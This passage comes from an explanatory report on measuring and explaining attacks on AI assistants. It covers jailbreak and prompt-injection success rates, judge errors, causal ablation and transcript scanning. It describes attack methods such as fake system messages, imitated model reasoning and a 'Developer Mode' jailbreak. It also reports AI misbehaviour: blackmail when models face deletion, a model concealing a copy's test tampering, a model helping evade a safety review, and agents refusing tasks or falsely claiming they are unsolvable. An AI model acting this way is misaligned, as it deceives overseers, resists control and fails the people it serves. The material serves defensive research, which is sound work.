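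Larsen recommends far fewer runs: one at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones and ten when mixing temperatures. These are enough to find the label a model gives most often, but someone testing for leaked invoices cares more about a rare leak than the typical summary. If a failure occurs in 5% of runs, three runs would miss it 86% of the time.

Once a failure has appeared, the tester can estimate its rate. If the assistant forwards the invoice in 34 of 50 runs, the observed rate is 68%, but another 50 runs would probably give a somewhat different figure. A confidence interval shows how much the estimate could be off through chance. The Wilson interval is a common choice for proportions, and Larsen uses it too. With an observed rate *r* in *n* runs, and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

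[*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 34 successes in 50 runs, this gives about 54% to 79%.

| Successful attacks | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 21% to 100% |
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 40% to 89% |
| 34 of 50 | 68% | 54% to 79% |
| 340 of 500 | 68% | 64% to 72% |
| 0 of 50 | 0% | 0% to 7% |

The simpler textbook formula relies on the central limit theorem and works badly with small samples. After ten successes in ten runs, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, while Wilson's formula gives 72% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using the simpler formula with fewer than a few hundred data points.

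All of this assumes that the tester fixed the number of runs in advance and counted every one. Someone who keeps trying until the attack works and then reports "1 of 1" has not measured a rate. The interval also covers only one email in one set-up. Running that email 500 times would measure its success rate precisely but would not show how well a reworded one works, so 20 different emails with 25 runs each would be better evidence of a general weakness. The tester should keep the results for each email separate, because an average of 50% could mean that every email works half the time or that half of them always work.

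An average success rate can conceal large differences between attacks. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes prompt injection tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing files and demanding a ransom, attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. When each attack was attempted 25 times, an average of 80% succeeded at least once. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance, practically every attack would have succeeded at least once in 25 attempts, so some attacks must have had a much smaller chance than others.

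Refining an attack until it works can make its success rate look too high, so CAISI's testers developed new attacks on a random subset of the test's office tasks and measured success on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. In a public red-teaming competition, CAISI also found that attacks that beat more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but not the other way round. One transcript of a successful attack on a robust model is therefore a good reason to test weaker models, though it doesn't replace those tests.

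### What counts as a success

A success rate can be precise but misleading if it includes answers that only look harmful. Earlier researchers had reported a 43% success rate on GPT-4 from translating forbidden questions into Scots Gaelic, and had printed the beginning of an answer that appeared to contain bomb instructions. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce this result in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, but the answers they received were mostly vacuous or incoherent. The full responses to the bomb question contained nothing anyone could act on. The excerpt had looked like a success, which is another reason to save the whole answer.

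Many earlier studies counted any answer without a refusal as a success. Souly and colleagues built StrongREJECT, a set of 313 forbidden requests with an automated judge that also scores usefulness. A refusal scores 0, and any other answer scores the average of its ratings for specificity and convincingness, each rescaled to 0–1. They compared this judge and several older ones with five people's ratings of 1,361 answers. Searching for refusal phrases overrated the answers by an average of 0.48 on a 0–1 scale, while the StrongREJECT judge was off by 0.01.

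Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks on three models, and most scored well below the figures in the papers that introduced them. Part of the explanation is that jailbreaks tend to make a model's answers worse. The researchers showed this by applying the jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model trained to remove its safeguards, and by wrapping ordinary exam questions in them for GPT-4o. Neither model had any reason to refuse, but the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals elsewhere still tended to lower the quality of the answers.

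These results weaken the claims for individual jailbreaks, but they don't show that the models were safe. An attacker who picked the best of the 37 for each request would have scored between 0.95 and 0.99, depending on the model.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found an even larger gap between judges. They tried eight attacks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests. They separately sent the same requests to Llama 2 without a jailbreak, 100 times each, and counted a request as successful if the answer selected from the 100 passed the judge.

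| How the judge decides | Translation attack, three models | Plain requests, 100 answers each |
|---|---|---|
| No listed refusal phrase | 96.0% | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 62.7% | 80% |
| Language model using StrongREJECT's criteria | 2.7% | 50% |

The translation attack ranked first among the eight attacks under the first two rules and last under the third. In 31 of 50 cases on one model, the answer chosen for scoring only translated the request back into English.

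The plain requests are more worrying for anyone who relies on a single test. With one answer per request, Llama 2 never failed under any of the three rules. With 100 answers per request, half of the requests produced at least one answer that the strictest judge accepted, and an informal check by one of the researchers put the figure at about 42%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training may make harmful answers less likely without ruling them out. However, they had not validated their judge, and judging more answers creates more chances for error. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of harmless answers, it has a 63% chance of accepting at least one out of 100.

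### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that can be meaningfully compared, and each rate must measure its quantity accurately.

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of breaking the first condition is a paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its new attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for an older attack. The researchers had generated one answer per request for the older attack, but for the new one they had generated 392 and kept the most promising. An attack that works only 1% of the time would succeed at least once in 392 attempts for 98% of requests. To test the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one attempt succeeded.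 The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, though with a different judge. Anyone who proposes a new attack should therefore show that it succeeds more often than sending the unmodified request the same number of times.

The second condition can fail even when both tests use the same judge. If the true success rate is *a*, the judge recognises a share *t* of real successes and it wrongly accepts a share *f* of failures, the measured rate will on average be

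*ta* + *f*(1 − *a*)

A judge that is equally accurate on two systems can still make one look safer than the other. Suppose attacks succeed half the time on both systems, and the judge labels 80% of the answers from each correctly. On the first system, it recognises 90% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 30% of failed ones as successes. On the second, those figures are 76% and 16%. The measured success rates will be 60% and 46%, so the second system will look safer only because the judge makes different mistakes on it. The requests can also be at fault, as in one set of supposedly harmful prompts that included a question about tips for using adult dating apps.

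Researchers must also choose which version of an attack to report. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested nine versions of PAIR, an attack in which one model keeps rewriting a request until another answers it. Against Mistral-7B, the best version succeeded on 69% of requests and the average version on 39.7%, while at least one version succeeded on 88%. For another attack, which teaches the model a code, the corresponding figures across 36 versions were 81%, 16% and 100%. Maple and colleagues want papers to publish all three figures. A defender will care most about the share of requests on which at least one version succeeds, since an attacker can try them all, but some of the extra coverage may come simply from having more attempts.

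Changing the number of attempts can reverse which of two attacks succeeds more often. Against one model, Nguyen and colleagues measured a 64% success rate for an attack that rewrites requests and 32% for one that hides them in a science-fiction story. When they cut the rewriting attack to a single search with fewer answers and gave the story attack five answers instead of one, the rates were 16% and 66%. Because they reduced the rewriting attack's searches and answers together, they cannot tell how much each reduction contributed to its lower rate.

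Developers' own documents have the same problem. VentureBeat compared what four developers had published about prompt injection by mid-2026, but nobody could rank the models from these documents. Anthropic's document for Claude Opus 4.8 gave results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, and OpenAI's for GPT-5.5 gave a single score on an internal test of known attacks. Google had published no prompt injection test for Gemini 3.

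To make a rate usable by others, Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting the number of answers allowed per request, the stopping rule, the judge and its threshold, and whether the percentage counts answers or requests. Researchers can rarely reconstruct these details later. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the existing logs were not detailed enough to reanalyse.

### Does asking for statistics discourage reporters?

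McGregor and colleagues found it hardest to insist on scientific rigour without dampening the participants' enthusiasm. Someone who finds a serious failure by accident may have no budget for 59 runs, and may have their account suspended for trying. If an organisation accepts only statistical evidence, it may never hear about the failure. This is a good objection to requiring such evidence, and the security engineer's story supports it, since small early payments kept the engineer going. However, paying for every single prompt didn't work, because it flooded the judges with jailbreaks.

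Some companies set a numerical threshold for reproducibility. OpenAI's (2026) safety bug bounty, launched in March, requires a prompt injection to be reproducible at least 50% of the time. It excludes jailbreaks, which the company covers in occasional private programmes. A reporter with 34 successes in 50 runs could be fairly confident of meeting the threshold, but 7 successes in 10 runs would not be enough, because the 95% confidence interval extends down to 40%.

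A threshold like this is reasonable for deciding which reports to pay for, but it is a poor measure of danger. An email that works one time in fifteen falls far below the threshold, yet an attacker who sent it to a thousand mailboxes could expect about 67 invoices.

It seems better to leave most of the repeated runs to the company. A reporter can send one complete transcript and say roughly how many attempts it took. The company has the exact version, the filter settings and cheap access to its own model, so it is in a much better position to do the other 58 runs.

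## How can one show why an attack worked?

Suppose the company has now sent its assistant the malicious email 50 times, and the assistant forwarded the invoice in 34 of those runs. Another 50 runs of the same email would give a more precise rate but wouldn't explain why the attack worked. To find out why, the engineers have to change something and see whether the rate changes.

### The causal test

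An element of an attack is a cause of its success if changing that element, with everything else held fixed, changes the probability of success. The element could be a sentence in the email, a line of the system prompt, a filter setting or the model itself. The size of the effect is the difference between two probabilities:

effect of *E* = P(success | do(*E* present)) − P(success | do(*E* absent))

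The "do" comes from the mathematics of causation. It means the tester puts *E* in or takes it out, rather than collecting runs where it happened to be present or absent. With a language model, the tester has to estimate each probability from repeated runs. For systems that only make predictions, researchers often explain a decision by finding a small change to the input that would reverse it. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) argues that this method needs rethinking for systems that generate text.

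*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) shows that collecting runs without changing anything can mislead. In 84.9% of 9,199 successful attacks from ActBench, a set of safety tests for agents, the malicious content reached the agent in a response from a service. That high share is not evidence that services are a more dangerous channel, because 84.6% of the tasks the researchers could classify were set up to deliver the content that way. After they adjusted for the type of behaviour and attack, the odds of success were 1.15 times as high for service responses as for the other channel, but the interval ran from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data could not show that either was more dangerous.

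Someone who reads a finished transcript and picks out the fatal mistake faces the same risk. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a catalogue of agent failures whose compilers noticed that agents often failed to check their work even in successful runs. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, cite evidence that a program that always names the last step can score 67% to 96% on existing tests of finding the decisive one. They built a benchmark that inserts the proposed correction into the run and lets the agent continue. When they forced a strong model to correct the last step, its score fell by 17.1 points.

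### Ways to change one thing

The simplest method is ablation, which means rerunning the model with one element removed or changed. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues automated this for all kinds of unexpected behaviour in *Would this change your answer?* (2026). In one case, Google's open model Gemma 3 27B explained a short script and misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses. When the function's two parameters were renamed from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. The names had misled the model, although they don't affect what the code does. In another case, a model had helped an employee secretly get round a safety review, and the investigation traced this to a line in the system prompt telling it to be "direct, honest, and bold". Each investigation took 5 to 15 experiments and cost about $1 to $2.

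Long runs are harder to repeat from the beginning because the agent may take a different route for reasons unrelated to the change. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), a study of how agents manage their context, therefore uses replays, which keep the earlier part of the run fixed and edit only what the model sees at one decision. Meng and colleagues did the same when they shortened the folder path in Claude's transcript and resumed the run.

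*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) applies the causal test to every step of a run. In Shah's example, a customer-support agent reads a message containing a hidden instruction, looks up the order, decides on a refund, issues it and writes a confirmation. Blaming the step that issued the refund would miss the earlier decision to give it. Shah's program goes back to a step, lets the model choose again under the same conditions, and records how often the run still ends badly. However, the model then also chooses again at every later step, so even an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which choosing again still makes a clear difference.

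A replay is only informative if the restored system behaves like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with a fixed program in place of a language model, in a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. They restored exact copies of 24 saved states, each with the random seed of the original run. When tools failed 5% of the time, replays from 9 of the 24 states differed from the original run. At a 20% failure rate, replays from 20 states did. The copies always agreed with one another, so comparing replays would not have revealed the problem. The snapshots had left out how far the program had got through its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every replay matched. None of the differences changed the final grade, so they may matter little in practice. Still, it is easy to replay a run without edits and check that it matches the original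 before drawing conclusions from an edited version.

The edited transcript also has to match the state of the world. If the assistant set up a rule that forwards mail, deleting that action from its history while leaving the rule in place creates a situation that could not have arisen. The investigator would have to start from a point before the rule existed.

Replacing or disabling a whole component shows which part of the system matters. At DEF CON, the judges could have rerun the successful attacks with a guaranteed refusal in place of WildGuard's permissive setting, and counted how many still worked. Microsoft's testers could have switched off any text filter for the model that obeyed instructions in an image but refused them in text. If the model had then obeyed the text too, the filter would have been the better explanation.

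An edit can also change an attack's success rate for reasons other than the suspected cause. Deleting a sentence from the hidden text makes the text shorter, so the success rate may fall because of the length rather than what the sentence said. Testers can check this with control edits, which separate the suspected cause from changes in length or wording. They might replace the sentence with a neutral one of the same length, or reword it and keep its meaning. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a study of repeated cooperation games in which researchers replaced nearly all of an 80-round history with invented cooperative rounds. One model's cooperation rose from 6.9% to 97.4%. The history was as long as before, so its length alone could not have explained the earlier lack of cooperation.

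Replays also need a control, because an agent may do better on a second attempt without any correction. Canale and Soulis let the agent continue five times from the corrected action and five times from its original action, then subtract the second success rate from the first. On 62 failed office tasks, Grok 4.7 had the largest gain of 13 models, 51.3 points, though its lead could be chance. There were five tasks that no model could repair.

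### Why removing one factor at a time can mislead

Suppose the engineers notice two features of the hidden text in the email. It imitates a system message (A), and it resembles the task that the employee has given the assistant (B). They write four versions of the email and run each one 50 times. These numbers are invented:

| Hidden text | Invoice forwarded | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| With A and B | 34 of 50 | 68% |
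| Without A | 31 of 50 | 62% |
| Without B | 30 of 50 | 60% |
| Without either | 4 of 50 | 8% |

Each feature is enough on its own for the attack to work, so removing one makes little difference while the other is still there. The rate falls by 6 points without A and by 8 points without B, and with 50 runs per version, chance could easily produce either difference. An engineer who tested only the first three versions would probably conclude that neither feature mattered. Removing both lowers the rate to 8%, which is 52 points below the version without B and 54 below the version without A. A filter that caught only fake system messages would therefore hardly reduce the leaks.

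An attack that needs both features can lead to the opposite mistake, because removing either one stops it and so each looks like the whole cause. Shah handles such cases with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages a factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be added. In the email example, A gets the average of 6 and 52, which is 29 points, and B gets the average of 8 and 54, which is 31. Together they make up the full 60-point fall. Shah tested the method on a made-up process that failed only if two particular steps both went wrong. The method gave those steps 0.44 and 0.45, and gave a third, irrelevant step about zero. So far Shah has validated it only on artificial examples like this one. The averages also leave out what an engineer most needs to know. Someone who saw only "29 points for A" would expect removing A to help far more than it does, so it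 is better to publish all four rates.

In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, to improve a company's email to investors. The company's files included a legal review revealing that its main client used the product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. Kimi added a warning to the email in 65% of runs. When the researchers changed the country to Sweden, the rate was 59%, which was not a clear difference. They then removed several other reasons for concern, including signs that the company was misleading investors. With those gone, the same change of country cut the rate from 19% to 3%.

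*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on this kind of investigation, lists three common problems: interactions between factors, incomplete removal, and side effects, where an edit accidentally changes something else that matters. As an example of incomplete removal, an engineer might delete the fake system header from the email but leave its official tone. In the Kimi study, the researchers replaced the surveillance of people with surveillance of vehicles to remove the ethical concern. The model then stopped citing human rights as a reason for its edits, but 26% of runs still mentioned some ethical reason, down from 84%.

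Testing every combination of factors soon takes too many runs. Five suspected factors have 32 combinations, which means 1,600 runs at 50 each. One can instead remove each factor in turn from the full attack, and add each one alone to a version that has none of them. Including the two starting versions, that makes 12 versions and 600 runs. The removals would show which factors the attack needs, and the additions would show which are enough by themselves, though this plan could miss more complicated combinations. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also systematically varies several aspects of an agent's environment to find out what contributes to unsanctioned behaviour.

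### Contributing factors and the single root cause

In all four versions of the email test, the assistant had permission to send mail to outside addresses. If the company had withdrawn that permission, no invoice would have leaked in any version. By the causal test, the permission is also a cause, and a bigger one than A or B. The engineers could have tested different wordings for months without discovering this, because an experiment can only reveal causes among the things it varies, and they never varied the permission.

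"Why did the attack work?" therefore has answers at several levels:

| Level | Possible answer | Way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The text imitated a system message and resembled the user's task | Remove each feature, then both |
| Model training | Training did not teach the model to ignore commands in retrieved text | Send the same email to a version with different training |
| System design | The assistant could send mail without asking anyone | Add a confirmation step and repeat the attack |
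| Organisation | Nobody had to approve new permissions | Examine approval records and interview staff |

All four answers can be true at once. Aviation investigators use their own four levels for much the same reason. An investigator who looks for a single root cause has to decide arbitrarily where to stop. An attack researcher might stop at the wording, and a manager at the missing approval. Ezell and colleagues point out that different kinds of factors suggest different remedies to different people. For example, a developer might check incoming text more carefully, while the company using the agent could block websites known to contain malicious text. They also warn against spending too much effort sorting factors into categories. A badly chosen training reward, for instance, could fit two categories because it is part of the system but also encodes a particular task.

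Searching for one decisive step has the same weakness. Canale and Soulis note that a benchmark accepting only one labelled step will mark an equally good repair at another step as wrong. Their own score credits any correction that works, even if it doesn't address the earliest cause.

Some levels are easier to test than others. Changing a sentence takes seconds, while testing an explanation based on training may require training a model again. An outsider can compare two models, but they will usually differ in many ways besides the part of training in question. In the Kimi study, DeepSeek v3.2 never warned the investors in the same situation. This shows that the choice of model matters, but not what in its training made the difference.

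Investigators can rarely rerun an attack to test its organisational causes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the relevant evidence as including changes made after release, documented safeguards, registers of accepted risks, and the routes by which staff approve or escalate decisions. It also describes a scheme for classifying incidents that labels each cause "known" or "potential". These labels would be useful in a report on the email assistant, where the engineers have tested the permission but may only suspect that a missing approval step led to it.

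Hindsight makes such suspicions look stronger than they are. After a leak, the permission to send mail seems an obvious mistake, but the person who granted it may have seen hundreds of harmless runs and a clear benefit to staff. A fair investigator has to ask what that person knew at the time. Canale and Soulis offer some evidence of how much hindsight can help diagnosis. They asked models to find the mistake in runs the models knew had failed, and separately to watch runs as they happened and prevent failures. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at explaining failures afterwards but the worst of five models at preventing them, scoring 14.5 points lower on the same runs. Hindsight may account for only part of this gap, since a model watching live could step in only before irreversible actions and lost points for each interruption.

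### Why jailbreaks work

*Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) summarises two training-level explanations for jailbreaks that Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023. The first is competing objectives. A model is trained both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can make these objectives conflict, for example by getting the model to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase. The second is mismatched generalisation, in which a model can process a kind of input that its safety training did not cover, such as encoded text. Both are still useful hypotheses, but a particular jailbreak may involve either or both. An ablation can help show which apply. If the same request succeeds when encoded but fails in plain English, with no other difference, the encoding is a cause.

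Researchers have also looked for explanations inside the model. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and a "direction" is a pattern in those numbers that may represent a concept. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a single direction that controlled refusal in the models they studied. One possible explanation is that jailbreaks work by making the model represent a request as less harmful.

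Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, cite a study in which models represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks but answered anyway. Another study found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. Kumar and Ahuja therefore look for a separate explanation of each jailbreak. They take a request that a model refused and a jailbreak version that it answered, then copy small parts of the model's internal state from the first into the second until the model refuses again. On a Llama model, this took about six changes on average, whereas earlier methods usually failed even after 20 changes.

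One jailbreak told the model that it was in a special "Developer Mode". Kumar and Ahuja restored the refusal by strengthening a feature that is normally active for harmful requests and weakening one that is active for harmless questions about code. They conclude that the jailbreak had suppressed the first feature and made the request resemble an ordinary coding question. The evidence that these changes restore refusal is good because the researchers made them and observed the result, although they judged refusal mainly from the first token. The meaning of the features is less certain. At an earlier layer of the same model, the last of five changes strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions, and this also led to a refusal. The researchers think they probably misinterpreted that feature.

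Tools that only read a model's internal state provide weaker evidence. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent a transcript and asked it to predict whether a particular edit would change the model's behaviour. The agent's predictions did not improve when it could also use one of three tools that describe what the model's internal numbers represent. The tools' descriptions usually included both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never included a statement that one caused the other. The behaviours were mostly simple, and the tools may do better on more complicated ones. In their summary for Anthropic's research blog, they recommend treating causal claims based on such tools as only suggestive for now.

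Other researchers look for causes in the prompt. *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* (2026) uses a large set of jailbreak prompts to infer which features directly affect success. Two of these were a positive character for the model to play and the number of steps in the task. Inferring causes from existing prompts carries the same risk as in the ActBench case, but the researchers also strengthened the features they had identified and found that attacks succeeded more often, which is closer to a real test.

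### Why prompt injection works

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) gives the clearest tested explanation of prompt injection. The software around a model uses tags to mark which text comes from the system prompt, the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning. Ye and colleagues argue that models largely ignore these tags and judge where text comes from by how it sounds.

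They tested this with an attack that adds invented reasoning, written in the target model's style, to a harmful request. Across six OpenAI models and the 313 requests from StrongREJECT, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with 0% to 4% for the plain requests and standard jailbreaks. The researchers then changed the argument and the style separately:

| Change to the invented reasoning | Success before | Success after |
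|---|---|---|
| Replace a plausible argument with an absurd one, same style | 63% | 60% |
| Keep the argument, remove the style of the model's reasoning | 61% | 10% |

The attack's success depended heavily on style and very little on the quality of the argument. The two experiments together are more convincing than either would have been alone. The rewritten text may also have differed in other ways, such as length, so a control rewrite that kept the style would have made the result stronger.

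Ye and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise each tag's internal effect on a model, using identical text inside different tags. They gave four models text written like a user's message but tagged as tool output, and the classifier still assigned it a 76% to 88% probability of being user text. In another test, an agent had to summarise web pages that contained a hidden command to upload a private file. The researchers introduced the same command in 212 different ways. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the classifier scored the command least like user text and 70% when it scored the command most like it.

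This last result is a correlation, although a strong one. The researchers varied the introduction, which changed how the command registered but may also have affected the agent in other ways. Their evidence for the role of style is better, because they changed the style directly. Tags also have some influence. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which models saw identical wrong claims in maths and logic problems, labelled either as their own thoughts or as coming from a user, a tool or memory. The models openly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the label changed to an outside source.

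Role confusion would explain feature A of the email, the imitation of a system message. Feature B may need a different explanation. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) distinguishes injections that pose as an authority, such as a system alert, from those that look like the document the user expects, such as payment instructions in a task about paying a bill. A filter can look for the language of a fake alert, but the second kind blends in with material that the agent is supposed to act on. This would be one reason why either feature could be enough by itself, and why a defence against one might not stop the other. In the same research, GPT-5 often asked for more details instead of carrying out the hidden instruction, which stopped the attack.

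*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) found that, in models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, the parts with the most causal influence on whether the model obeyed an injection were in the last third of the network. Detection also worked best there. However, a detection method based on average internal patterns transferred less well to natural-sounding and indirect injections, the kind the email assistant would face.

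### The model's own reasoning as evidence

An assistant's chain of thought might accurately describe what happened in one run and still lead the engineers to the wrong repair. Suppose it reads "The system notice requires me to forward this invoice." That seems to identify A as the cause, but in the invented test the assistant still forwards the invoice in 62% of runs without A.

The model's stated reasoning is often incomplete as well. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that a faithful explanation must include every critical cause of the answer, and that unfaithful reasoning can still persuade readers. Researchers usually test faithfulness by adding a hint to a question and checking whether a model that changes its answer mentions the hint. In 2025 tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test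 to 12 open models, with 498 multiple-choice questions and 41,832 runs. The models acknowledged the hint 39.7% to 89.9% of the time when it had changed their answer.

The type of hint also mattered, and models acknowledged hints that appealed to a user's opinion only 53.9% of the time. These measurements are uncertain, since three automatic ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 points apart. By a simple keyword count, models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of their final answers. An investigator who has only the final answer will therefore miss much of the evidence in the reasoning. The models were answering exam questions, so the rates may be quite different for an agent under attack.

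An influence that a model doesn't mention may act throughout its reasoning, so there may be no single sentence where the reasoning goes wrong. *Thought Branches* (2025) generates reasoning many times from chosen points, with and without a hint, and finds that an unmentioned hint has a small but continual influence on the whole text. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into the reasoning, observes what follows, and finds that how much the reasoning affects the answer depends on the difficulty of the task.

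A model's reasoning can help someone detect bad behaviour even if it does not explain it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, found that success at one does not guarantee success at the other. In a study of factual questions with hints from an authority, a monitor could tell which answers had changed, but seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism. In a study of security vulnerabilities, the researchers found internal representations that influenced the answer, but a monitor did no better than always guessing the most common result.

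Asking a model for its reasons also gives mixed results. When Aditya and Gerson required Kimi to justify its edits to the investor email, it mentioned protecting investors in 100% of the runs in which it gave a warning, legal compliance in 97% and ethics in 84%. But in the experiments, removing the ethical content had by far the largest effect, cutting warnings from 65% to 35%, while telling Kimi that investors faced no risk cut them only to 54%. Making Kimi rank its reasons was much more useful than getting an unordered list, because it then put human rights first, in line with the experiments.

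A model's reasoning can be especially misleading when it seems to reveal a sinister motive. In one well-known test, models facing deletion sometimes blackmail a person, and their reasoning includes sentences about self-preservation. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, researchers found that those sentences had a negligible effect on the rate of blackmail. Removing one prompt instruction, which told the model to consider its ability to continue pursuing its goals, cut the rate in Claude Opus 4.1 from 86% to 18%.

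The most convincing investigations use the model's reasoning to find hypotheses and then test them. *Model Incrimination* describes this as a two-step method that seeks several independent experiments pointing to the same cause. Aditya and Gerson used this approach to study why DeepSeek R1 concealed that an earlier copy of itself had tampered with a test. R1's reasoning often included remarks that it was the same model and should be consistent. When the researchers changed the story so that a human whistleblower had done the tampering, the rate of concealment fell from 46.9% to 7.4%. For other models it fell by at most half. The researchers then returned to the original story and repeatedly regenerated the reasoning to remove sentences about the earlier copy. This lowered the rate to 33.0%, so the remarks had an effect, but a much smaller one than changing the story.

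## How are causes looked for across thousands of transcripts?

The engineers who sent their assistant the malicious email 50 times already knew which attack to study. Once the whole staff uses the assistant, the company will collect thousands of transcripts, most of which contain no attack. Nobody can read them all, let alone rerun each one with something changed. Investigators use log analysis to help decide what to test. They search for features that recur in failed runs, count how often each one occurs and choose the most promising.

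Much of the method comes from people who check benchmarks, because they have many transcripts and often have to explain a strange score.

### The seven steps

Dubois and colleagues describe a seven-step pipeline and apply it to Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises in which an agent has to find a hidden string. They ran each exercise 10 times, and the scores were unexpectedly low.

1. Define the purpose. The team wanted to know whether something had made the scores invalid. They noted the conditions too: each run could use up to 2.5 million tokens, with no limit on time or actions.
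2. Prepare a database. They removed empty and incomplete runs and checked that each model had the same number of runs per test. With other hacking tests included, the database held 1,247 transcripts from four models.
3. Explore the logs. In low-scoring runs, the team found agents that declined important steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. They then searched the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". This turned up a few refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many different words.
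4. Refine the question. "Can we trust these scores?" became "Do refusals explain the failures?" The signs to look for were open refusals and evasive or irrelevant activity.
5. Develop a scanner, which is a program or model that searches many transcripts for a defined pattern. The team had a language model sort each run into one of four classes: no refusal, partial refusal followed by real progress, indirect refusal (avoiding the task without saying so) and persistent refusal. In early trials the scanner sometimes carried on with the hacking exercise instead of grading it, so they rewrote its instructions.
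6. Validate the scanner. A researcher labelled a validation set by hand, and the scanner chose the same class for 99.0% of 400 samples.
7. Use the results. The team counted each model's refusals. They could also have rerun the affected exercises, or checked whether some exercises led to more refusals than others.

The 99.0% is impressive, but refusals are fairly easy to recognise and one researcher supplied the labels. During validation, the team also noticed that some models gave up and claimed the exercise was unsolvable or the environment faulty. They added this behaviour to the definition of indirect refusal, then tested the revised scanner on their existing validation set. A fresh set would have been a fairer test.

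The new definition also mixes two possible causes. It would count an agent as refusing even if the agent gave up because a program was missing, a problem that could be fixed by installing the program. In an earlier review of its own tests, UK AISI found that several agents often resigned from difficult tasks, and about 30% of their messages suggested that the task could not be solved with the information provided. Someone has to check whether such a claim is true before calling the agent's response a refusal.

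Step 2 is risky in security work because a run that crashed may be the one in which the check on recipients failed. An investigator should count the incomplete runs and look at some of them before removing them.

### Which transcripts to read, and how much of each

A random sample shows what usually happens, while a targeted sample is better for finding failures. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading runs of different lengths, runs from every score category, and tasks on which repeated attempts gave different results. They also recommend reading runs that hit a limit and runs that succeeded suspiciously fast, since the agent may have found a shortcut. For the email assistant, good targets would be every run in which it wrote to an outside address and the runs just before and after an update.

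An investigator can cover many more transcripts by reading only the start and end of each. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading about five turns on either side of an event of interest, which they say can be more useful than reading the whole run. This is enough for a crashed tool or a missing program, but not for a failure that depends on something much earlier, such as a permission the user withdrew 40 turns before. The refusal scanner also needed whole transcripts, because an agent may refuse at first and comply later.

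In one test conversation with a Singapore coffee brand's ordering assistant, a customer asked what was in the cart, mentioned a dairy allergy and told the assistant to confirm the order anyway. A reviewer who saw only the final reply could judge its tone but not whether the order was safe. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared the assistant's automatic quality check with a full human review of 100 conversations. The check failed none of the conversations, while the reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

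In a set of 220 conversations, the language model judge wrote 114 notes about problems with the cart or the confirmation step. It had no suitable category for them, so 113 ended up under "brand voice", and the check that could block a release never used the judge's scores. The study is therefore better evidence that the system was badly connected than that the judge could not detect such defects. A company that relies on a scanner should plant a known failure and make sure that the alarm reaches a person.

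### Checking a scanner against human labels

Two numbers describe how well a scanner finds something. Recall (also called sensitivity) is the share of real cases that it flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real cases. Suppose the company has 10,000 transcripts and the assistant leaked an invoice in 20 of them. A scanner gives these invented results:

| | Leak | No leak | Total |
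|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 100 | 118 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 9,880 | 9,882 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

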